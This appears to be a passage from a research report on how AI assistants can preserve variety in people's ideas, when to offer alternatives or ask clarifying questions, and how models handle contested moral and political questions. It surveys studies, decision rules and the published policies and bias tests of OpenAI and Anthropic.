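If the problem was that GPT-4's ideas were too similar, more varied ideas should help. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, had GPT-4o write 300 plots as ten invented characters, or personas. One persona, Carlos, was a comedy lover from the Caribbean whose plots included one about a floating hotel that drifts into space. Plots by different personas had an average similarity of 82.9, compared with 91.0 for 30 plots GPT-4 wrote in response to Doshi and Hauser's request.

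Wan and Kalman then repeated the writing experiment with 97 stories. People wrote alone or could request either one plot or up to five, which the program drew at random from the 300. This time the stories written with AI ideas were no more alike than the solo ones. Their similarity scores were 0.49 points lower with one plot and 0.36 points lower with up to five, and neither difference was significant. But the study was small, and no group received ordinary GPT-4 ideas, so the evidence that personas made the difference comes from comparing two separate experiments. In both experiments, the number of ideas had little effect on how similar the stories were.

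A larger experiment shows that seeing five options can still make people's writing more alike. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, March 2026), 644 people invented metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a very boring class or living in a very messy room. About half were not native English speakers. One group saw five complete metaphors from GPT-4o before writing and could ask for more. Their metaphors were more alike than those of people who wrote alone. Among native speakers, the average similarity to the rest of the group was 0.46 for those who saw the metaphors and 0.42 for those who wrote alone.

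Another group wrote a metaphor first and then saw five AI-written explanations of it. Their metaphors were about as varied as those of people without AI. When Dong and Yakura included the explanations in the comparison, however, this group's texts were also more alike than those written without AI, so people converged in the part where the assistant offered wording.

An assistant could preserve variety by asking users for their own ideas first, but many people might not want that. Readers rated metaphors as more apt and better explained when the writers had seen ideas first. Native speakers' metaphors also seemed more novel, with larger gains among the weaker ones. Each writer therefore had a reason to prefer seeing ideas first, even though it made the whole collection less varied.

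### Two assistants with different roles

*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a second assistant keeps essays varied. The study analyzed essays by 247 people, who each wrote one argumentative and one creative piece. Some had no AI, some had either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, and some had both. For those with both, the models had different roles. In the argumentative task, one model raised counterarguments and the other commented on logic and evidence.

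Like Padmakumar and He, the researchers compared the essays' key points. The average similarity was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The increase with one assistant was statistically significant (*p* = 0.033), while two assistants did not differ significantly from none. The most relevant comparison here, between two assistants and one, fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.065), so the evidence for adding a second assistant is encouraging but not conclusive.

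Even if the difference had been clear, the experiment couldn't have shown what caused it, because the group with two assistants had more feedback, specialized roles and two models. One assistant with two roles might have done as well. Having two models in use across a group wasn't enough to keep its essays different. In the one-assistant group, some people used Claude and others used GPT, and their essays still became more alike. The assistants also commented on people's drafts, so the result may not apply to assistants that offer several complete answers to choose from.

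Essay quality improved about as much with one assistant as with two, but people who used two felt overwhelmed or confused more often. One found it distracting when suggestions from ChatGPT and then Claude "suddenly pop up", but a person with only ChatGPT wanted many more examples "so I can choose a couple". In a separate mathematics experiment, people solved 65% of problems unaided after working with a tutor and two error-prone AI classmates and 59% after working with the tutor alone, but the difference was not significant.

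### Different answers for different users

An assistant can also vary its answers between users without showing anyone a list. The researchers for *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* asked for creative explanations of odd events, such as stars vanishing from the sky one by one. In one part of the study, three annotators grouped answers that expressed much the same hypothesis. They did this for 20 answers from each arrangement on each of two questions:

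| Source of the answers | Average number of distinct hypotheses among 20 answers |
|---|---|
| **People alone** | 7.5 |
| **One model, copied unchanged** | 1.8 |
| **A mixture of models and personas, copied unchanged** | 7.2 |
| **People using ideas from one model** | 7.7 |
| **People using ideas from the mixture** | 8.5 |

The gap between 1.8 and 7.2 is large. If everyone copied the answer the mixture gave them, their answers would be almost as varied as those of people thinking for themselves, even though each person would see only one answer. No people took part in the copying conditions, since copying reproduces the model's answer. The smaller differences in the table mean little because they come from only two questions.

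Hypotheses also stayed varied when people wrote their own from an AI's ideas, even when all the ideas came from one model. This seems to conflict with Dong and Yakura's result, but their participants saw finished metaphors. Here the ideas were phrases of three to five words, so people still had to work out the hypothesis themselves. The task also matters, since short stories written from one model's ideas were slightly less varied in the main experiments than stories people wrote alone.

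A company may not need several models to vary its answers. In the main experiments, giving personas to a single Qwen model raised the variety of copied answers by 24% of the human level for hypotheses and 31% for stories. Adding four other models raised it by a further 20% and 15%. Varying the source mattered less when people wrote the final answer from a list of ideas. In that case, personas and extra models together lowered variety by 2% for hypotheses and raised it by 8% for stories.

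Dong and Yakura are more skeptical. They gave three models personas based on the real writers' ages, languages, education and other details. The most varied model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached only about 75% of the diversity of people writing alone. They argue that spreading users across providers would not restore the missing variety, since different models give similar answers. But they compared each model with people separately, so they did not test how varied the three models' answers would be when combined. Their personas also described ordinary backgrounds, which may change a metaphor less than a persona like "crime-novel enthusiast" changes a story.

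The share of people who use an assistant matters as well. Let *D* be the probability that two randomly chosen people have different answers. It equals 1 minus the sum of the squared shares, so the effective number of answers is 1/(1 − *D*). If a fraction *x* of people use the assistant, then

*D*(*x*) = (1 − *x*)²*D*ₕ + *x*²*D*ₐ + 2*x*(1 − *x*)*D*ₕₐ

Here *D*ₕ is the probability that two people without the assistant differ, *D*ₐ is the probability that two people with it differ, and *D*ₕₐ is the probability that a person with it differs from a person without it. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity* uses a more general version that accounts for degrees of similarity.

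Suppose people without AI are spread evenly over the ten answers, and the assistant always gives the same one. Then *D*ₕ and *D*ₕₐ are both 0.9 and *D*ₐ is 0. If half the population uses the assistant, *D* is 0.675 and the effective number is 3.1, the same as when everyone chooses from the fixed menu. If 90% use it, the effective number falls to 1.2.

An assistant can add variety when only some people use it. If people without the assistant split evenly between two answers and the assistant always gives a different one, the effective number of answers rises from 2 to 3 when one in three people use it, then falls to 1 when everyone does. Variety also peaked at partial use in several arrangements of the experiments with a mixture of models and personas. An early study of a new assistant could therefore find more variety and miss a later decline.

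### Objections to random answers

Random answers are a poor choice when people need to agree. If two colleagues ask how to write dates in a shared spreadsheet, different answers will cause mistakes even if both are valid. Inconsistency can also make an assistant look less capable, as it did in the experiment with passages about Nobel laureates. A program could avoid some of these problems by storing the answer it drew for each user and repeating it when that user asked the same question again. Answers would still vary from one user to another.

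Unequal quality is a more serious problem. Suppose the ten answers are remedies, of which one works for 80% of people and the others for 70%. An assistant could divide its recommendations in different ways:

| How often it recommends the best remedy | Share of people helped | Effective number of remedies |
|---|---|---|
| **Always** | 80% | 1 |
| **Half the time, with the others equally often** | 75% | 3.6 |
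| **As often as each of the others** | 71% | 10 |

The middle option keeps more variety than the fixed menu did but leaves five more people in every hundred without a working remedy. Any benefit from testing the other remedies goes mostly to people who ask later, so it is hard to justify doing this to patients who only want to get better. With two equally good proofs, no one is left without a working answer, although a student might find one proof much easier to follow.

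The answers must also all be good. Raising the temperature is a crude way to vary them. Dong and Yakura found that at a temperature of 2, GPT-4o mini became more varied than their other simulated writers, but about one word in seven was gibberish. It would be safer to have the model list answers, check them, and have an ordinary program pick one at random. Asking the model itself to pick at random may not work, as Jang and colleagues found with GPT-4o.

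*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* simulated communities of scientists with and without AI advice. Random advice helped only with problems that could be split up, because even good advice may not suit the person who receives it. When the AI's part of the problem was completely independent of the rest, random advice did slightly better than personalized advice. But in every condition, communities that received random advice were less varied than those without AI, since the advice still drew everyone toward a small group of successful colleagues.

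Users who don't know that an answer was drawn at random may assume that it is the best one or the one everybody gets, and two friends who compare different answers may wrongly conclude that one answer is mistaken. The assistant could say that its answer is one of several good ones and offer to show others. A student who received Euler's proof would then know to ask for another. But if everyone who asked received the same list, people would again be choosing from a fixed menu, so the assistant would have to vary the list as well.

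## When a question calls for alternatives

Someone who asks for a joke may want a new one each time, while someone who asks how many divisors 196 has wants the same number every time. An assistant that offers alternatives therefore has to judge which requests need them and how the alternatives should differ. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, start from functional diversity, which is a difference between two replies that a user would find meaningful for the task, as opposed to different wording. They divide requests into eight categories and define a meaningful difference for each:

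| Type of request | Example | What makes two replies meaningfully different |
|---|---|---|
| **One correct answer** | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing, since the answer should stay the same |
| **Several correct answers** | Any one Spanish-speaking country | A different correct answer |
| **Random choice** | A roll of an imaginary die | A different option |
| **Problem with one solution** | The number of divisors of 196 | A different method |
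| **Problem with many solutions** | A comfortable room that uses little energy | A different solution or method |
| **Factual inquiry** | Why Isaac Newton is famous | A different factual perspective |
| **Creative writing** | A riddle | A different plot, tone, point of view or other creative element |
| **Advice or opinion** | A good Mother's Day gift | A different view |

Some questions can be solved by several methods but have only one correct answer. You can count the divisors of 196 by listing all nine, or by writing 196 as 2² × 7² and multiplying 3 by 3, because a divisor can contain zero, one or two factors of each prime. A reply of "eight" would be a mistake, not an alternative. A detective story can have many versions, but changing the detective's name makes little difference, while having the culprit tell it makes it a different story.

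The categories are less clear-cut than they look in the table. The example of a question with one correct answer has two, because Mexico is the largest Spanish-speaking country by population and Argentina is the largest by area. Requests for practical guidance can count as problems to solve or as requests for advice. Still, when two of the researchers independently sorted 200 requests, they disagreed about only 11.

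### Do people see the same differences?

Jain and colleagues asked 22 professional data labelers to judge 105 pairs of GPT-4o replies as "same" or "different". Half of the labelers used their own sense of what a user would find meaningful, and the rest saw the definition for the relevant category. The two groups' majority verdicts agreed closely (correlation 0.90), so the definitions seem to match what people notice without them. Agreement between individuals was lowest for creative writing, at 74%.

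Language models given the category and its definition also judged the pairs much as people did. Their judgments correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 with those of labelers who had seen no definitions, compared with 0.78 for an embedding measure and 0.63 for a measure of shared vocabulary. But each category had only 15 pairs of replies, all fairly short. The researchers also dropped the mathematics problems with one solution because several labelers couldn't follow them. The study therefore doesn't show whether people recognize different methods of proof, on which Lee and colleagues found that annotators sometimes disagreed.

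### Classifying a request before varying the reply

An assistant can first decide which of the categories a request belongs to, then follow an instruction written for that category. For a problem with one solution, the instruction is to solve it using several different strategies. For a question with one correct answer, the replies may differ only slightly in wording. Jain and colleagues tested this method on 344 requests, with five replies to each. Three commercial models from 2024 and 2025 chose the right category 82% to 86% of the time, compared with 46% and 56% for two small open-weight models.

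Telling a model simply to give a "different" answer worked as well as the specific instruction when a request had several correct answers or called for a random choice. On mathematics problems, this general instruction produced no variety of method, while the specific instruction produced two or three strategies. On questions with one correct answer, the general instruction led to about two different answers on average, so at least one was usually wrong. With the specific instruction, the commercial models consistently gave one answer.

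That consistency can hide wrong answers. Nearly all the questions with one correct answer came from SimpleQA, a test designed to be hard for language models, on which GPT-4o is right less than 40% of the time. If a model names two different winners of the same award, a user can see that its answers are unreliable. An instruction to keep the answer the same removes this warning.

The evidence mostly suggests that varying replies does little harm to their quality. When Jain and colleagues measured variety by vocabulary and quality by a reward model, GPT-4o's more varied replies scored clearly worse. When they instead counted functional differences and had language models grade each reply from 1 to 5 against a checklist for that request, the loss almost disappeared. It was more noticeable for the open-weight models, partly because they often chose the wrong category. Some of the loss measured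 by the reward model may reflect a preference for familiar text, which *Verbalized Sampling* found in human ratings. But a five-point scale can miss small losses, and the human labelers judged only whether replies differed, not which was better.

### A decision rule for one user

The categories describe how alternatives should differ, but not whether a particular person needs one. Most people who ask for a Spanish-speaking country are content with the first. A simple rule compares the expected benefit of a second answer with the time it takes to read. Let *p* be the probability that the first answer fails the user and the second one fits, *L* the loss that the second answer would then prevent, and *c* the cost of reading it. The assistant should add the second answer if

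*p* × *L* > *c*

Every user spends time reading the alternatives, but only a fraction *p* of them benefit. If reading the alternatives takes 20 seconds and missing a needed one wastes ten minutes, including them saves time overall when *p* is above 20/600, or about 3%. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to ambiguous questions, where covering several interpretations is worthwhile if the added accuracy outweighs the added length.

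Under the rule, alternatives need to differ in substance. A second answer that only rewords the first fails whenever the first does, so *p* is zero. The rule also limits the length of a list. Suppose each answer has an independent 50% chance of suiting the user. The second answer then helps an additional 25% of users, the third 12.5%, the fourth about 6% and the fifth 3.1%. With a threshold of 3.3%, the assistant should stop at four, or sooner if its answers tend to fail for the same users.

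Here is how the rule might apply to four requests. The numbers are rough guesses, chosen to show how much the cases differ:

| Request | Chance that the second answer helps | Loss avoided | Expected saving | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The capital of France** | 0.01% | 10 minutes | 0.06 seconds | 5 seconds |
| **A good book** | 25% | 2 hours with the wrong book | 30 minutes | 20 seconds |
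| **The cause of a headache** | 0.1% | A month of untreated illness | 43 minutes | 20 seconds |
| **A proof for a student** | 20% | 30 minutes of being stuck | 6 minutes | 10 minutes |

When someone asks for the capital of France, a second answer would waste their time. But a question about Bolivia's capital calls for both Sucre, which the constitution names as the capital, and La Paz, where the government sits, and mentioning both makes the reply only a few words longer.

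How useful it is to recommend a second book depends on when the reader finds out that the first is unsuitable. Someone who has already read the first can ask for another in a few seconds, so a second title saves almost no time, but someone who discovers the problem after two hours of reading loses much more.

When a reply about a headache mentions a serious illness, unnecessary clinic visits can take more of readers' time than the extra reading. If the mention sends one healthy reader in ten to a clinic for three hours, it adds an average of 18 minutes, which is still less than the 43 minutes it is expected to save. But mentioning an illness with a probability of one in 10,000 would save only about four minutes, so it would no longer belong in the reply, although it would if only reading time counted. A short list of warning signs may be better than a list of illnesses, because readers without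 those signs can ignore it.

A second full proof fails the test, but a sentence saying that another proof uses Fermat numbers takes only a few seconds to read, and students can ask for that proof. The rule also undervalues the second proof because it counts only the cases in which the first one fails. A student who fully understands Euclid's proof may still learn something by comparing it with another.

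All of this assumes that people can tell which answer suits them. If a second answer could help 10% of users but only half of them recognize that, it helps only 5%. If another 6% abandon a good first answer because of it, the second answer harms more people than it helps. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiments, a dissenting adviser made people less willing to accept good advice, which suggests that this risk is real.

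### One policy for millions of users

The rule counts only the effect on the person who asked, but a company applies the same policy to everyone. Suppose a less common remedy would help 1% of users, saving each of them ten minutes. That averages six seconds per user, but reading about the remedy takes 20, so the average user loses 14 seconds. For a million users, that is about 3,900 hours. But 10,000 of them would use the remedy, and others could learn from their experience whether it works, a benefit the rule leaves out.

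A company could get some of the benefit, with much less time lost, by showing the remedy to one user in 100. The loss would then be about 39 hours, and 100 people would still try the remedy. Whether that is enough depends on whether anyone records and shares the results.

There are good reasons to take a reply's effect on other people into account. No user notices 14 seconds, and each benefits from what others have tried. A company can't avoid influencing the population anyway, because giving everyone the same answer also influences it.

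The objection is that the user asked for help and did not volunteer to explore on behalf of others. The benefit to others is also hard to measure, so a company could use it to justify almost any departure from what users want. Much of the evidence for this benefit comes from simulations.

This objection is strong when the alternative is worse for the user, but weak when the answers are equally good, as with two valid proofs. Briefly mentioning an alternative also seems acceptable, because users can see it and ignore it. An assistant should get a user's consent before giving them a worse answer for the public's benefit.

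### Four ways to handle an ambiguous request

When a request is ambiguous, the assistant can also ask what the user means. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, use the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" as an example. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. An assistant has four options, and their costs depend on the task. Suppose one reading has a probability of 70% and the other 30%, and compare the question about the snake with a request for a long research report:

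| What the assistant does | Time lost on the question about the snake | Time lost on the report |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers the likelier reading** | 9 seconds | 6 minutes |
| **States its assumption and answers** | 11 seconds | 3 minutes |
| **Asks which reading the user means** | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
| **Answers both readings** | 4 seconds | 10 minutes |

These averages use invented times. Correcting a wrong answer about the snake takes 30 seconds, reading a stated assumption takes two seconds, and reading a second answer takes four. A report takes ten minutes to produce and ten to read. A user who sees a wrong assumption at the top can skip the reading but has to wait for a new report. A clarifying question takes 15 seconds to read and answer. With these times, answering both interpretations is best for the snake question, and asking first is best for the report.

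The table makes answering without comment look better than it is, because it is based on the assumption that the user will notice a mistake. Someone thinking of the 2016 film might accept "Sterling Holloway" and never find out that the answer is for a different film. If the assistant states its assumption, the user can read it in two seconds and see the mistake.

Berant and colleagues compared three of these options on trivia questions and on questions about financial documents. They used a small model, Gemma 2 9B, and a second copy of it played the user, who knew which reading was intended. The scores measure how far the words of the final answer overlap with those of the correct one, from 0 to 100:

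| Policy | Ambiguous trivia | Clear trivia | Ambiguous finance | Clear finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always answer directly** | 14.3 | 35.6 | 52.3 | 71.5 |
| **Always ask first** | 16.3 | 31.9 | 62.7 | 68.9 |
| **Always answer several readings** | 15.7 | 33.8 | 54.6 | 63.3 |

Asking clarifying questions helped most when users' questions were ambiguous, especially in finance, but direct answers were best for clear ones. An assistant therefore has to recognize ambiguity to benefit from asking. The older models that Su and Cardie tested seldom asked clarifying questions. When told to judge whether questions were ambiguous, however, most of these models labeled many clear ones ambiguous, so an assistant that relied on such judgments would often ask unnecessarily.

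Answering several interpretations of a question has a similar problem. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, a model that did this scored 83.0 for similarity to the correct answers on ambiguous questions about a passage of text, compared with 75.1 for a system that asked clarifying questions. The systems used different underlying models, so the format may not explain the difference. On clear questions, only 41% of the answers the model listed were correct, so a reader would have had to discard the rest.

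There is only weak evidence that stating an assumption is a sensible compromise. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details from research questions and gave them to three AI agents that search for sources and write reports. Most often, the agents did not detect the gaps. When they did, they usually stated an assumption and went ahead. In three of four comparisons, the reports with stated assumptions lost more quality than the reports where the agent had detected no gap.

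Stating an assumption didn't necessarily make the reports worse. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents may have noticed only the more serious gaps. Their test also gave no one a chance to reply, and the main purpose of stating an assumption is to let the user correct it. More worryingly, the sources supported the reports' claims about as well as before, even though the reports answered the original question less well. A user who checks the citations may therefore find nothing wrong with a report that answers the wrong question.

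### When a clarifying question is worth asking

A clarifying question can be relevant but useless. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) lists four conditions for a good one: a direct answer would have been wrong, the user can answer the question, the model couldn't find the right answer without the user's help, and the model can answer correctly once the user has replied. The last condition is easy to overlook. Tang and colleagues point out that a model that has information about only one of the *Jungle Book* films can't answer a question about the other, so asking which film the user meant might not help.

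The assistant should also ask about whatever affects the result most. Wen and colleagues studied two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, and found 176 cases in which a researcher's final question contained information missing from the first version. The missing information concerned scope, such as a period or place, in 45% of cases, technical terms in 37%, and preferences about the answer in 33%. In their experiments, vague scope or terminology usually did more harm than missing preferences. An agent that can ask only one question should probably ask about scope rather than format.

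*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that calculates whether to ask the user a question or act at once. The program lists what the user might mean and gives each possibility a weight. For each question it could ask, it finds the best action after each answer the user might give and averages the values of those actions. It asks only if this average, minus a penalty for the question and answer, is higher than the value of acting at once.

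On household tasks with simulated users, the program satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions. It asked about a fifth as many questions as that model, and did about six points better than an assistant that always asked. When users could easily correct an answer afterwards, the program often found no benefit in asking first. This is why a chatbot can often guess where an agent that spends money should ask. Real users may be less patient than simulated ones, or less sure of what they want.

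### Urgent requests, single recommendations and actions

Some requests are hard cases because 20 seconds of reading can do far more harm than usual, or because showing alternatives is impossible. If a pan of oil is on fire, the time spent reading a comparison of three ways to put it out could do harm. The reply should start with one action, such as turning off the heat and covering the pan with a lid, and then tell the person to get out and call the fire service if that fails. The second instruction is an alternative, but people who succeed with the first don't need to read it. Giving answers in the order people would need them can therefore prevent most of the delay.

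A user may also ask for only one recommendation. Jain and colleagues include a request from someone who wants a name for an Indian son and says that multiple options make them anxious. The assistant should give this person only one name. Of the two sample replies, one suggests "Kabir" and the other "Rohan." If different parents receive different names, the population keeps some variety without anyone having to consider a list.

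An assistant asked for one recommendation should still mention any condition that could make it harmful. If it recommends ibuprofen as a painkiller, for example, it should say that the drug is unsuitable in late pregnancy. The reply can still give a single recommendation, with a few words about who should not follow it.

When an AI agent acts for someone, whether it should ask a question first depends on how hard a mistake would be to undo, as well as how likely it is. Suppose a user asks for a flight to Birmingham, and the agent is 90% sure that this means the city in England rather than the one in Alabama. The agent can't book both flights and let the user pick, so it has to guess or ask. If the ticket costs $600 and the airline gives no refunds, guessing has an expected loss of $60, so a 15-second question is well worth asking. If the user will check the booking and can cancel it for free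 in three minutes, the expected loss from guessing is 18 seconds, about as long as the question takes.

*AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarifying an unclear goal would raise agents' success rate by about 15 percentage points. But the benefit varies between models. In *LHAW* (2026), being able to ask questions raised GPT-5.2's success rate on a set of software tasks by 22 points, to 91%, but did not change Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Agents that asked selectively tended to gain more from each question. This is partly to be expected, since an agent that asks only its best question will have a high average gain per question even if it leaves other gaps unfilled.

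*Asking What Matters* (2026) found that, across 700 software tasks with missing details, information about errors was more strongly linked to success than abstract descriptions of the goal. Users can often copy an error message even if they can't explain what is wrong with the program.

Agents also need to ask at the right time. According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), clarifying the goal loses nearly all its value once an agent has done 10% of the work, while clarifying the inputs remains useful until about halfway. An agent that works overnight should therefore ask about the goal before the user goes to bed. If a new doubt arises later, the agent could wait hours for an answer. It can first do the work that any interpretation of the request would require, or choose a step that the user can reverse, such as placing a free hold on a seat instead of buying it.

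## Contested moral and political questions

People disagree about whether assisted dying should be legal even when they understand the question in the same way. An assistant therefore can't settle it by asking a clarifying question, as it could if it didn't know which flight a user wanted to book. It can give one answer, describe the answers other people give, or argue for whichever view the user requests, and people also disagree about which of these it should do.

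### Three ways to represent many views

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model could serve people who disagree. An Overton pluralistic model sets out the whole range of reasonable answers in a single reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable at a given time. A steerable model faithfully takes on a particular perspective. A distributional model gives each answer as often as members of a chosen population do.

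Suppose that 60% of a country's adults support assisted dying for the terminally ill, 30% oppose it and 10% are undecided. If 1,000 people ask a model whether it should be legal, the three aims lead to different results:

| | What one user sees | What the 1,000 users see between them |
|---|---|---|
| **Overton pluralism** | The cases for and against, and the view that strict safeguards could make it acceptable | The same range of views 1,000 times |
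| **Steerable model** | The requested perspective, such as that of a hospice doctor who opposes the change | As many perspectives as users think to request |
| **Distributional model** | One view | About 600 replies in favor, 300 against and 100 undecided |

Distributional pluralism is the easiest of the three to score, because researchers can compare a model's answers with a survey. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists OpinionsQA and GlobalOpinionsQA as two widely used sets of survey questions for this comparison. If the model in the example favored assisted dying in 95% of its replies and opposed it in 5%, its total variation distance from the population would be 0.35. But matching the population exactly would do little for an individual user, who would see only one side of the argument, determined by chance. The aim makes more sense for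 a researcher simulating a survey, though someone still has to choose which population to match.

Steerable models help people who already know which view they want to hear. *Reflections and New Directions* counts personalization as a form of steering, since it moves a model toward one user's values. A model that personalizes its answers without being asked may only repeat what the user already thinks.

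Overton pluralism is most useful to someone who wants to understand the disagreement. The *Roadmap* defines a model as Overton-pluralistic if its reply to a question includes every reasonable answer and no unreasonable ones. Ordinary training may already push models partly in this direction, because long replies tend to mention a few perspectives, though not every reasonable one.

Sorensen and colleagues accept that the Overton window may be hard to define. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as containing perspectives that are both defensible and socially acceptable, but these two standards can conflict. In much of the United States in 1800, defending slavery was socially acceptable and demanding women's right to vote was not, so a model that followed the opinion of the time would have included the indefensible view and left out the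 defensible one.

### False balance

False balance is the error of presenting positions as evenly matched when they aren't. Suppose a reply spends two paragraphs on the claim that childhood vaccines cause autism and two on the evidence against it. Even if every sentence accurately reports what somebody believes, a reader could conclude that the question is open, when large studies have repeatedly found no link.

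An obvious remedy is to give each view as much space as it deserves. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, tells models to divide their attention according to how widely people accept each view and how well the evidence supports it (OpenAI, 2025). These two standards can give very different results. Suppose 40% of the public but only 1% of specialists believe a claim. In a 300-word reply, the claim would get 120 words based on public acceptance, but only three if specialist opinion were used to measure the evidence.

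It helps to work out what kind of disagreement a question involves. Informed people may disagree with one another, the public may dispute something specialists consider settled, or the question may mix facts with values.

Only parts of the public dispute whether vaccines cause autism. An assistant should say plainly that vaccines don't. It can also explain how the belief spread, which is probably more useful to a worried parent than a paragraph arguing for it.

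Economists disagree about whether a modest rise in the minimum wage reduces employment. Some employers may hire fewer people when labor becomes more expensive, but employers with little local competition for workers may have been paying less than they could afford, and may keep everyone on. A reply should report both arguments and the conflicting evidence. But almost all economists would expect a tenfold rise to do harm, so whether the question is disputed can depend on the size of the rise.

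The debate over assisted dying mixes fact and value. Whether safeguards stop relatives from pressuring patients is a factual question that data from places that allow assisted dying can help answer. How much risk of such pressure is acceptable so that people can choose when they die is a value judgment that data can't settle. An assistant can separate the two parts by stating clearly what the evidence shows and where it has gaps, then describing how people weigh the risk. A plain list of arguments for and against would obscure the fact that two people can agree about every study and still vote differently.

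This sorting has two weaknesses. It relies on specialists, and most of them can be wrong at once, as they were for decades about the cause of stomach ulcers. An assistant at the time would have misled people less if it had also described how strong the evidence was. The sorting also has no place for moral questions on which informed people agree, such as whether slavery is wrong. No experiment can settle that question, but a reply that gave both sides would be absurd.

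### What OpenAI asks of its models

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values: being faithful to what people intend, avoiding harm, being honest, helping people decide for themselves, and taking care over everyone affected. Models should still approach questions objectively by default, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but a model should not adopt one based on a guess about what the user would like to hear. Someone whose earlier messages sound conservative should therefore get the same answer about taxes as anyone else, unless they ask for the conservative case.

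The October 2025 edition gave more concrete examples. OpenAI wanted models to describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance when asked whether euthanasia should be legal. Models asked whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal were to say clearly that these are wrong. A model asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports was supposed to say yes, and OpenAI's example of a bad answer began with "This is a complex question". In another example, a user insisted that the model pick a side in a debate, and the model gave the result of an imaginary coin toss.

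These examples are probably still a fair guide, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz also criticizes many of the new examples as too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. The same criticism applies to the older ones. Euthanasia and genocide are easy to classify under OpenAI's rules, but the rules give a model much less guidance on questions such as whether it is wrong to eat meat.

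Developers who build products on OpenAI's models have more freedom to take sides. In one example from 2025, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the model is supposed to say no and argue against the policy. OpenAI acknowledged that the user might not know about the instruction. It set a stricter rule for ChatGPT itself, under which customization by third parties must not introduce biases that undermine people's ability to form informed opinions.

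OpenAI's reason for the default is that an assistant should help humanity rather than shape it. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company doesn't want to settle moral questions for society. The new edition does let a model question a user's choices. Under a passage Mowshowitz quotes, a model may point out that someone could regret sending an angry email, but it may not treat its prediction of what the person would eventually decide as the person's decision.

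### What Anthropic asks of Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, asks Claude to protect users' independent thinking, partly out of concern about the influence of a model that talks to very many people. If 1,000 newspaper columnists, split evenly on an issue, each persuade 1% of their 100,000 readers, the effects cancel out, but an assistant that persuades 1% of its 100 million users moves a million people in the same direction.

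Anthropic discourages Claude from taking political sides. In a statement before the 2026 US midterm elections, it said it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and rigor, a principle from Claude's constitution. It rewards replies that reflect chosen traits. *Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness* reports that one of these traits is answering so that no one could identify Claude as a conservative or a liberal. Anthropic also repeats the instructions on neutrality in the system prompt, the text that precedes every conversation on Claude.ai.

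That trait discourages partisan opinions, but it could also discourage plain statements of fact. A model may sound partisan when it clearly states a finding that one party's supporters mostly accept and the other's mostly reject. Another of Anthropic's published traits describes Claude's role as informing people rather than challenging their existing beliefs. This conflicts somewhat with independent thinking, because a good challenge often makes someone think again. Anthropic describes the process as experimental and regularly revises the traits.

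Neutrality doesn't remove an assistant's influence either, since even a balanced reply can make opinions more alike if everyone hears it.

### Tests of political balance

Both companies published tests of political bias in the fall of 2025, during what Fortune (2025) describes as the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI".

Anthropic's test uses pairs of prompts on the same topic, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. A Claude model grades whether the two replies engage equally well with each user's request. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that the score also takes account of opposing perspectives and refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% for even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.1 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

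Readers might distrust a company that uses its own model to grade its own model, so Anthropic repeated the grading with GPT-5 on 250 of the prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders' scores differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on whether the grader counts such a reply as bias.

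Even-handedness in this sense is symmetry between two replies, so a model could score well by writing each user an excellent one-sided essay that leaves out other reasonable views. Symmetry can also reward false balance. If one user asks for the evidence that vaccines are safe and another asks for the evidence that they cause autism, equally persuasive replies would be a failure.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports a test that scored models' replies to about 500 prompts on 100 topics for five kinds of bias. The models showed moderate bias when prompts were emotionally charged, and OpenAI found less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models. OpenAI's operational definition of bias tells graders what to look for but doesn't establish what an unbiased answer would be. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*,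 goes further and objects that OpenAI never defines bias. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it.

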